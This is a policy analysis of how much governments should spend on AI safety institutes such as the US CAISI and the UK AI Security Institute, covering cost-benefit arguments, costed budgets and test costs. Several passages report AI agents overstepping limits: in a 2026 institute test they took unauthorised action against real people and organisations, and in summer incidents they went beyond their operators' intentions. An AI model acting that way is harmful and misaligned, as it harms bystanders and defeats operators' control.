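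Shulman and Thornley evaluate a specific list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, such as better protective equipment and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens. They estimate that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the measures would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Even with a heavy discount of 7% a year for a full decade, it is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive.

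Their arithmetic avoids Jones's confusion of units, but the 0.1 points are again a judgement. They defend the figure by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This seems a modest claim for the list as a whole, most of which concerns pandemics, but it provides little information about the AI measures alone. If the case for testing models is weak, a strong case for disease monitoring does not make up for it.

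Later work tries to describe how safety research lowers the risk instead of assuming a smooth curve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose regulator limits the monthly danger and the delay. In his numerical example, the final model's danger is 57 times the permitted level, so safety knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. This takes about 17 months if all computing is devoted to safety. Development can last at most 30 months, so the company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

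Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. His starting point, a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed, is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than an estimate from data. His model therefore doesn't fill the gap in Jones's, but it does show that the value of extra time, like the value of extra money, depends on the unknown productivity of safety research. If that productivity is low, a country could accept a long delay and gain little protection.

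His companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts the losses from safety work as services that customers go without, rather than as lost GDP. In its model, doing most of the safety work early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller, because early knowledge protects against every later AI model. In older growth models, including one by Jones, societies can instead shift more resources to safety as they grow richer.

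### How large is the risk?

Jones takes his initial 1% from the lower end of expert opinion, and his critics disagree about whether even that is reasonable. His main source, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports researchers' beliefs, which do not rest on any record of past catastrophes because there have been none. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It argues that economics can help predict how such a system would behave, as it has with ants and birds. This objection applies only to the scenario in which AI acts on its own, and not to the risk of a terrorist using an AI-designed virus.

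Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reply that spending is justified even if the estimated risk is low. In the April 2026 revision, they estimate that people would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid both a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that an initially well-behaved AI causes extinction 50 years later. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% in one of their central cases.

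These percentages are not comparable with Jones's 15.8%. They measure what people would pay for a guarantee that the danger is gone, and the model does not estimate the cost of providing one. The people in the model are also much richer than anyone today, because AI has raised economic growth to 5–40% a year, so giving up a tenth of their consumption would hurt far less. Growiec and Prettner urge caution because they infer how a whole society feels about extinction from how individuals spread their spending over time.

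In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but doubts that the usual value of a life fits extinction. Using that value assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of individual deaths. She tests this against asteroid defence, where a single event could also kill everyone. By her estimate, the United States has spent about $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids and has cut the chance of a collision that would wipe out its population by 12 in a million over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones.

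Perhaps Americans mind extinction less than economists assume. Chevalier also suggests that they find very small probabilities hard to judge, and a survey she cites points that way: only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Her comparison says more about what governments will pay than about what they ought to pay. Anyone who expects Congress to apply the official value of a life to AI should nevertheless note that it hasn't done so for asteroids, where both the danger and the remedy are much better understood. (Chevalier also asks why one country should pay for a benefit that all share.)

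### The comparison with global health charities

Some critics of Jones's figure point out that charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of the $10 million per life that he uses. They argue that if the aim is to save lives, the money should go to malaria nets and vaccinations, which have a record of success.

The $10 million is the most that Americans would pay to prevent a death among themselves, and the $5,000 is what it costs to prevent a death elsewhere with malaria nets. Someone who would pay $10 million to save their own life would not consider $5,000 a bad price for saving someone else's. Jones asks whether people should consume less to be safer, and the cost of malaria nets is irrelevant to that question.

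The comparison with charities becomes relevant when a government or donor has a fixed sum for saving lives and counts all lives equally. The charities could save 2,000 people with CAISI's $10 million. To prevent as many expected deaths among the world's 8.2 billion people, the institute would have to lower the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 4 million. If only American lives count, it would have to lower it by 1 in 170,000. These thresholds, too, are an original illustration. Both are much harder to reach than 1 in 340 million, though still small beside a risk of 0.1% a year. Researchers have measured the charities' results, but even whether the institute would lower or raise the risk is a matter of judgement. A cautious donor who values every life equally would therefore have good reason to prefer the charities.

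### Why the total is not an institute's budget

Jones's percentages cover everything a society might do or give up to reduce the risk. The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was mostly lost output, and very little of it was public spending. Jones's slides list slowing development and concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research among the possible remedies for AI risk. A country could give up 1% of GDP through these measures without spending anything on AI testing.

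Slowing AI progress might not count as mitigation. In Gan's model, each month that a powerful system is in use adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger system. Slower progress adds months and leaves the number of steps unchanged, so it helps only if safety research makes good use of the time. It can also lead to more deaths by delaying cures. Jones had earlier asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. Fairly cautious people would accept a risk of 2% at most. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because dying from AI is little different to them from dying of cancer.

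Jones does not say who should spend the money or on what. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times column, the money would presumably pay for computer scientists, computing, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. The column cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI, about 0.03% of the roughly $300 billion that Jones considers justified. His most cautious statement, repeated in May 2026, is that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. He has also asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund the spending.

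Even $100 billion is about 10,000 times CAISI's budget, and more than any plausible number of testers could use. Shulman and Thornley value lives much as Jones does, but they start with a list of things to buy. They allow at most $10 billion over ten years, or $1 billion a year, for AI safety research and governance in the United States, and a national testing institute would get only part of that.

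## What an institute costs when staff, computing and tests are added up

Another way to set a budget is to list what the institute has to do, count the people, machines and buildings this takes, and add up their costs. Three American policy groups published budgets of this kind for CAISI in 2025 and 2026, with totals from $26 million to $155 million a year. The totals differ so much mainly because the groups want CAISI to do different amounts of work.

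### The $67–155 million proposal

The highest figure is in the Federation of American Scientists' mid-2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes enlarging CAISI into a centre called CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The centre would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, research how to keep models reliable and under control, and warn the president directly of severe AI threats. It would have 80–150 technical staff. Of all employees, 40–60% would do technical research, 25–35% security work such as attacking models to find weaknesses, 10–15% policy work and 15–20% support.

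Most of the set-up cost probably comes from security rather than computing power. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. CAISI+ would therefore have a computing site that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by hostile states. The site could be small, with 128–512 of the processors that run AI models, compared with the 16,000 that trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. At an assumed $50,000 per processor, 512 of them would cost about $26 million, one-sixth of the lowest set-up estimate. The memo also cites a warning that no existing data centre is secure enough, so the builders would have to do new research first, which makes the set-up estimates somewhat doubtful.

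The $67–155 million covers only the running costs. The memo suggests authorising the centre for five years. Set-up and five years at full strength would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion, an average of $98–210 million a year. The actual total would be somewhat lower because the centre would need at least 18 months to reach full strength.

Borrowing premises is a cheaper option for some secret work. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the memo, suggests using secure rooms and computers at the energy and defence departments for top-secret tasks.

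### Two budgets built from staff numbers

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes $59.2 million a year for CAISI. Of this, $34.2 million would pay for 100 employees, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The employees would include ten experts each in cybersecurity, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence on models, and 20 scientists for general testing. Each employee would cost $342,000, which is a $190,000 salary plus 30% of that salary for benefits and 50% for indirect costs.

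IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, costed two versions of CAISI in 2026. An "equipped" version, able to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, would cost $84 million a year:

- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million for sharing findings, working with companies and shaping international standards
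- $3.5 million for bringing AI expertise into government
- about $32 million for leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing

A "limited" version at $26 million would run basic tests and write baseline standards.

IFP estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 and a multiplier of 1.8, which matches NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These figures imply about 185 employees for the equipped version and about 57 for the limited one.

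The two groups' estimated costs per employee differ by only about 2%, which makes this the firmest number in the debate, firmer than their totals. IFP's budget includes an extra 10% that may count some overheads twice, and without it the total would fall from $84 million to about $76 million. IFP also compared its staffing with the British institute's, so the similarity between its $84 million and the British £66 million is not independent evidence for either figure. The groups disagree most about outside work. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* allots a third of its budget to contracts, grants, events and travel, while IFP allots less than a tenth to contracts and grants.

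A costed budget shows what a list of tasks would cost, but not whether each task is worth doing. All three groups want a stronger CAISI, and anyone who wants a bigger budget can add tasks to the list. Jay Obernolte, the congressman who sponsored a bill on CAISI, put the center's needs near $100 million a year but conceded that nobody could yet know the exact amount, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

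### What $10 million, $30 million and $100 million would buy

As an illustration, the table below applies IFP's unit costs to three budgets. It assumes about one support employee for every six technical ones, the upper end of IFP's range. The largest budget also includes a secure computing site at $40 million a year for five years, a total of $200 million, which is within the set-up range for CAISI+.

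| | $10m a year | $30m a year | $100m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 19 | 57 | 113 |
| Support staff | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Cost of staff | $7.7m | $23.1m | $46.2m |
| Other overheads | $0.8m | $2.3m | $4.6m |
| Contracts and grants | $0.8m | $2.5m | $5.1m |
| Computing | $0.7m | $2.0m | $4.1m |
| Secure site | none | none | $40.0m |

*Amounts are rounded.*

With $10 million, the institute could test models seriously in one or two fields. Ten cybersecurity experts and nine biologists would fill every technical post, leaving nobody to test for loss of control or write standards. Even an institute that does no testing could cost more. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an independent institute of this kind, with about 14 scholars, for roughly $12 million a year.

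The $30 million institute resembles IFP's limited version. It could test whether new American and foreign models can help with weapons and cyberattacks or contain backdoors (secret triggers that change a model's behaviour). It could also send a small team to international standards bodies, but would have little capacity to work with companies or intelligence agencies. It could not afford the secure site, since its entire budget over five years would total $150 million, slightly less than the lowest set-up estimate for CAISI+.

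The $100 million institute could test models in all the main fields and hold the weights of the most sensitive ones at its own secure site. Without that site, the same money would pay for about 220 employees instead of 132. The site's value depends on how often companies would hand over their weights. If they only let the institute query models on company computers, the extra staff would be more useful.

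All these figures assume government pay. The $195,200 salary is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and IFP acknowledges that senior researchers would need more, which special hiring rules allow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more at companies, FedScoop reported. If matching a company's offer took a hypothetical salary of $500,000, paying it to all 57 technical employees of the $30 million institute would add about $23 million a year, including benefits at 30%. The institute would then have to cut about 30 of those posts or raise its budget by about three quarters.

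### The price of running a test and of building one

Published prices for running tests are surprisingly low. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from the hardest cybersecurity test run by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). Zero Energy is a simulated company network. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for it, and has to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in.

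OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, the units of text that companies bill for. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the fastest GPT-6.2 run cost about $50. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000.

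An hour of an employee's time also costs $168, at $350,000 a year and 40 hours a week. If someone spends a working day reading the record of a run, that costs eight times as much as the run itself. Testers need to read the record because a score alone can mislead. IFP notes that they have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out, for example, whether it failed because the question was faulty.

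Building the Zero Energy test cost far more than running it. The institute took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. One person working on it for five months would have cost about $146,000 at the American rate, as much as nearly 870 median runs, and the real team was presumably larger. AISI's job advertisement *Cybersecurity Engineer* also gives most of the post to building tests, with 60% for designing and developing them, 30% for infrastructure, and 10% for research and communication.

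How often an institute has to pay for new tests depends on how long the old ones last. IFP expects that many can run for years before they need major updates, so staff can build them first and then move on to other work. The institute's experience with Zero Energy, a simulated network, casts doubt on this, at least in cybersecurity. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time the institute used the test. A model had first completed The Last Ones, an easier simulated network, only in April. A solved test can still measure weaker models, including the freely downloadable ones that the National Cyber Security Centre expects to reach similar ability in 2027. But it cannot show how much further the strongest models have advanced, so an institute that wants to measure this has to keep building new tests.

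More realistic tests would also cost more. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and keeping one on duty for a median run would cost about $2,600, roughly 15 times as much as the run itself. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models an easier start than the institute intended, and engineers need time to find and fix such faults.

Token bills can also rise. For The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute gave the strongest models about ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its researchers have found that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears, so an institute that spends less on runs may underestimate the danger. Some useful work still costs very little. In a 2026 exercise on the institute's own research platform, a model used less than £150 in tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, and the institute spent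 less than £1,000 on tokens for the whole project.

Besides tokens and test designers, an institute has to pay for testing dangerous abilities safely. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The AI Security Institute has since changed the security of its testing environment and says more work remains.

Because building a test costs much more than running it, institutes can save money by sharing tests. A small country needs much the same tests as a large one, so its costs do not shrink with its population. The British institute has published its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Tests that contain secret information about weapons are harder to share.

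### How fast an institute can use more money

An institute cannot hire staff as quickly as a government can increase its budget. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how fast the American government could bring in AI experts during a crisis. Even expedited hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret-level security clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take from six months to more than a year.

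Suppose an institute with 22 employees and a $10 million budget receives $30 million for the coming year and tries to grow to 66 employees. If the 44 recruits start halfway through the year on average, about $7.7 million of the money for their posts goes unspent. Many of them would still be waiting for security clearance at the end of the year. Until they were cleared, they could build unclassified tests but not tests that use classified information, such as information about nuclear weapons.

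Some of the best candidates cannot get a security clearance because only American citizens qualify. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that the Institute for Law & AI cites. People from AI companies often own shares or options in their employer, which can create a conflict of interest under federal rules. Agencies also lack hiring managers with enough technical knowledge to recognise a good applicant, which more funding can fix, though not immediately.

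The institute could instead spend the money on outside contractors. The Institute for Law & AI recommends keeping experts on retainer and creating a reserve corps of people who already have clearances, arguing that permanently employing hundreds of specialists at company-level salaries would be prohibitively expensive. A reserve makes sense for emergencies but is a poor substitute for permanent staff in routine testing, where a team may spend five months on one test and then have to start the next.

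Access to models depends even less on the budget, because companies grant it voluntarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that more money might not give CAISI the authority to do its job, since neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so a larger budget would have paid for more assessments without making them public.

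Supporters of larger budgets reply that hiring is slow partly because funding is insecure. Someone who leaves an AI company for a government institute usually accepts lower pay and may have to sell shares. The job is even less attractive if Congress could cut its funding the following year, and getting a top-level clearance can take longer than a one-year budget lasts. Kratsios told the House hearing that recruiting talented people for temporary tours of duty "does require resources". Transformer suggests that establishing CAISI permanently in law might help it attract talent, and the Federation of American Scientists memo calls for a multi-year appropriation reserved for CAISI+.

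The reply is convincing about hiring and construction, which both take longer than a budget year. It does not answer the other objections, because a five-year budget would not change the pay ceiling, the citizenship rule or the companies' freedom to withhold models. A government that wants a $100 million institute would probably get more for its money by guaranteeing a budget that rises to that level over several years than by approving the full sum for one year and reconsidering it the next.

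## The United Kingdom: from £100 million in 2023 to an extra £120 million in 2026

The British AI Security Institute already has a multi-year budget, which American advocates want for CAISI. Ministers planned a small cut when they set that budget in 2025, but in October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million, twice the institute's planned funding for 2026/27.

### The sums so far

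| Announced | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | initial sum | announced for the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 2025 | £66m | 2025/26 | allocated |
| June 2025 | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | planned allocation, £60m a year |
| October 2026 | £120m | none in the Treasury's announcement | announced as an addition |

The £100 million is a poor baseline because the taskforce also looked for uses of AI in public services, while the later figures are for the institute alone. The £240 million came from the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it was part of £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government had published in January 2025. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), then divided the £240 million equally over four years.

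DSIT called its figures a guide, so the institute's spending may differ from them. The ministry planned to move money between years where projects ran late, and to take it from programmes that underspent. An institute that struggles to hire may therefore lose funding for posts it cannot fill in time.

### The planned cut

The £60 million for 2026/27 was 9% less than the £66 million of the year before. DSIT said in a footnote that the money would maintain current operations, but did not explain how the institute would do this with £6 million less.

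The ministry's total research budget was due to grow faster than inflation, and only two of the nine lines in its plan fell in 2026/27. One of the two was Britain's payment towards EU programmes, which fell partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was winding down. Funding for ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30.

Inflation makes the cut larger. At 2% a year, the Bank of England's target rather than a forecast, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £55 million bought in 2025/26, leaving the institute with 16% less in real terms. At 3%, it would have 19% less. The higher rate is worth considering because, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), conflict in the Middle East and the invasion of Ukraine have pushed up costs for families and businesses. To keep the purchasing power of £66 million for four years,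 the institute would have needed about £277 million at 2% inflation, £37 million more than planned.

The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of the cybersecurity tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to tests the institute published in May. At that pace, the tasks become more than five times as long in a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend. An institute has to replace its tests more often when models improve this quickly, but it does not need five times the money to test them.

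### How much a year is £120 million?

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, says the extra money is for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. It does not state what period the money covers, though it does for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth.

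If the institute received the whole £120 million in one year, its budget for that year would triple, but the increase would be far smaller if the money were spread over the rest of the decade. The sum therefore can't be compared with CAISI's annual budget. The ratio of about eight to one between the two institutes is based on the older British budget, so it is probably too low now, but how much too low depends on the period the £120 million covers.

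If all of the £120 million arrives by March 2030, the institute will have £360 million for the four years. At 2% inflation, about £37 million of the extra money would reverse the planned cut, and the other £83 million would pay for growth.

Anyone who wants to follow the money will also need a different set of accounts. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT, and responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. (The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government, which is not the taskforce of 2023.)

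The move could help the institute, since it now belongs to the department closest to the prime minister, but it could also drive staff away. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Experienced testers take months to replace, so losing even a few would offset some of the benefit of a larger budget.

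### The rest of the October package

Press reports gave much larger totals. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put the package at around £600 million. After the Budget speech, Koopman (2026) put it at more than £700 million in *Budget 2026*. Both totals include money for British AI companies, a chip design academy and regional projects. The security items add up to £479 million, and the institute gets a quarter of that.

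| Security item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory, £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | cyber defence with AI agents |
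| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | detecting and responding to AI agents that escape their intended controls |
| Cybersecurity in public services | £24m | hospitals, schools and local authorities |

The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The institute does different work, which includes testing whether AI models could help someone create such a threat.

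OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits, which let its researchers use the companies' models for free. These credits are not public spending, and adding the full amount to the laboratory's £100 million would triple its apparent budget. Their value depends on the prices the two companies charge, so providing them probably costs the companies less than £200 million.

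The National Agentic Security Unit is closer to the institute's work. The unit will deal with agents after they have acted, while the institute mostly studies what models might do. If another country gave both jobs to its AI safety institute, a fair comparison would add the unit's £40 million to the UK figure.

Some of the package may not be new. In September, Narayan said the government had committed £115 million under its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one for AI biosecurity and one for a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The October package funds the same two areas, and it is unclear whether its £165 million and £40 million include any of the September money. The Treasury listed the institute's £120 million separately from both amounts.

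### The Treasury's argument

The Treasury argued for AI safety spending mainly on the grounds of economic growth, whereas Charles Jones argues for it from the value of the lives at risk. The Treasury expects AI to make the country richer, but only if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers that AI creates or worsens. It also expects better security to give investors the confidence to build in Britain and to encourage businesses and public services to adopt AI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes the government's statement in the Budget that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure".

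The Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. At the lower estimate, if people worked the same hours, yearly output would be roughly 4% higher after ten years, or £120 billion a year in an economy of about £3 trillion. The institute's extra £120 million would therefore pay for itself if the institute's work secured one thousandth of that gain for a single year.

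As with the break-even calculation for lives, a low threshold does not show that the spending is effective, and £12 million or £1.2 billion would also seem sensible by the same test. The Treasury does not explain in its announcement how it arrived at £120 million.

Some evidence suggests that weak security holds the economy back. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Such precautionary shutdowns cost businesses money even if nobody attacks them.

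The claim about adoption is weaker. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports that high upfront costs were among the top barriers to adopting AI for British firms of every size, according to a March 2026 poll by techUK and the research company Public First. Government testing of a model will not lead a firm to buy software it cannot afford. Faster adoption also increases the number of systems that can go wrong, and the Budget acknowledged that the risks grow as organisations deploy AI more widely. James Mackay of the security training company MetaCompliance told Professional Security that safeguards and policy would take time to catch up with the adoption that the package encourages.

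Even if the argument is right, it is a clearer case for direct defences than for testing. A water company can fix a flaw that the new vulnerability centre finds in its network, but when the institute finds that a model is good at breaking into networks, someone else still has to act on the finding.

Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. That suggests spending money on applying what experts already know. But he also said that every organisation affected had met its own country's cybersecurity standards. If so, the standards need improving, and the institute will provide evidence for that work. Ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Assessment Framework, a government cybersecurity guide, to cover increasingly autonomous AI.

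The growth argument has a political advantage over Jones's because a minister can accept it without taking a view on human extinction. It may also influence what the institute studies. Tests for cyberattacks directly serve the Treasury's purpose, but research on whether much more capable future models will obey people has no obvious benefit within a budget period. If ministers judged the institute only by its contribution to growth, that research would be easier to cut, even though it matters a great deal to those who fear a loss of control.

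### What the government had been asked to spend

techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission and called the £120 million "a welcome win". Its response to the Budget does not mention how much it had asked for, so the sum cannot be measured against its request.

The one-third rule does not set a budget for an institute. The planned cut would have lowered the institute's share of public AI research funding by less than two percentage points.

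The three costed budgets for CAISI are a more useful comparison, although they are American. At the late October 2026 exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million. That is a third more than the $59.2 million in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, slightly less than the $84 million that IFP calculated for a fully equipped CAISI, and within the $67–155 million that the Federation of American Scientists memo gives as the running costs of a much larger centre.

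Even before the October addition, Britain planned to spend about as much on its institute as American advocates recommend for the United States. With the addition, its spending will exceed at least the lowest of those recommendations by a wider margin. The comparison is approximate because pay differs between the two countries and IFP's figure is not independent of Britain's.

### What the money has produced

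The institute's money first pays for technical staff and grants, which are the easiest things to count but don't show whether anyone is safer. It has more than 100 technical staff. Besides the Alignment Project, it runs a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the maximum grant as £200,000, so the fund can support at least 25 projects if it spends everything.

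Published measurements are better evidence, because other researchers can examine them. The AI Security Institute recently compared the cybersecurity skills of open-weight and leading closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

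A company can block a criminal's account, but it cannot take back a model that the criminal has downloaded. The gap therefore gives governments a rough idea of how long defenders have to prepare once a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model. By the institute's measure, that time has become shorter.

The institute has also published a study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people. Narayan relied on its cybersecurity tests when he explained the summer's incidents to Parliament.

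The most valuable result would be for the institute to find a serious weakness in an unreleased model and for the developer to then fix it. None of the findings above is an example. Outsiders rarely see such fixes, because the faulty version is never released and the developer may have good reasons to keep the details secret. Parliament would learn more from a yearly count of the weaknesses the institute reported, and of those developers fixed before release, than from the number of staff. The institute could provide this count without revealing how any weakness worked.

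However, in one of the institute's own tests, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had deliberately given the test access to the internet. It stopped all related activity once it detected the problem, then investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run and strengthening the isolated environments the agents work in. These measures cost money and slow testing down, so part of any new budget will go on running the same tests more safely.

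### A larger budget and the companies' consent

The institute's access to models depends on agreements with individual companies, such as a new one on research with Google DeepMind. The £120 million does not give it a right to see any model, and a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of such a right as a gap in November. The White House's reported intervention in September showed how a dispute elsewhere could interrupt the institute's access.

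If a company withdrew, the institute could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and it could test closed models after their release as a paying customer. But it would lose the chance to test closed models before release, when the developer can still fix a problem before the public is exposed to it. It might also lose the versions with reduced safeguards that developers sometimes provide for testing. Without them, testers may learn how well a model refuses dangerous requests but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

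More funding may indirectly help the institute secure companies' cooperation, since companies have more reason to work with testers who find things their own staff miss. techUK describes the institute as a genuine source of technical expertise and influence. This reasoning applies best when a developer wants to know about its model's faults, and less well when it expects a damaging result, is in a hurry to release, or faces objections from its own government.

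A legal power would help in the first two cases, for instance if Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. In the third, an American company might have to choose between Washington and the British market. A developer could also avoid such a law by keeping a model for its own use, and British testers would again depend on its goodwill.

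## The United States: $10 million a year and proposals for up to $100 million

Britain's institute has a planned budget until March 2030, while CAISI gets its money one year at a time. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, FedScoop reported. The administration and members of Congress have since proposed between $15 million and $100 million a year, but by early December 2026 none of these proposals had produced any money. (The American fiscal year begins on 1 October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.)

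### Three years at $10 million

Congress probably didn't make a new decision about the institute when it provided the $10 million for 2025. It funded the whole year with a stopgap law that kept most accounts in the commerce and science budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

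Congress did set funding for fiscal year 2026, but President Trump signed the law only on 23 January, almost four months into the year. The House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* in the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. The explanatory statement that accompanied the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less and still followed the statement. Some articles mistakenly attribute the whole $55 million to CAISI.

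According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, the funding agreement also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models.

CAISI's budget stayed flat that year, while funding for all of NIST's laboratory programmes, which include its AI work, fell from $857 million to $844 million. NIST's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the new total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen individually.

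Transformer reported that CAISI also had a $10 million loan, split across two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan brought CAISI's resources for 2026 to about $15 million. This is why Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The loan is not an allocation, and CAISI's annual resources will fall by a third when it runs out unless Congress replaces it.

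### Why NIST starts from $11 million

In its documents, NIST lists CAISI's 2026 budget as $11 million and does not explain the extra $1 million. It may come from the rest of NIST's AI budget. NIST also lists $56 million for AI, $1 million more than the $55 million minimum Congress required, but the match could be a coincidence.

The documents also give different figures for the administration's 2027 request for CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the formal request, gives $27 million, while Gates and Szakal's slides give $28 million. Both figures describe the same request, which would raise NIST's total AI budget to $73 million. The slides show an increase of $17 million from the $56 million that Congress provided for 2026. The submission shows an increase of $16.1 million because it first adds $0.9 million to the 2026 amount for inflation.

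### What the administration wanted to buy

The White House asked to more than double CAISI's budget, the only programme increase in NIST's 2027 request. It proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by ending the projects chosen by members of Congress. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million.

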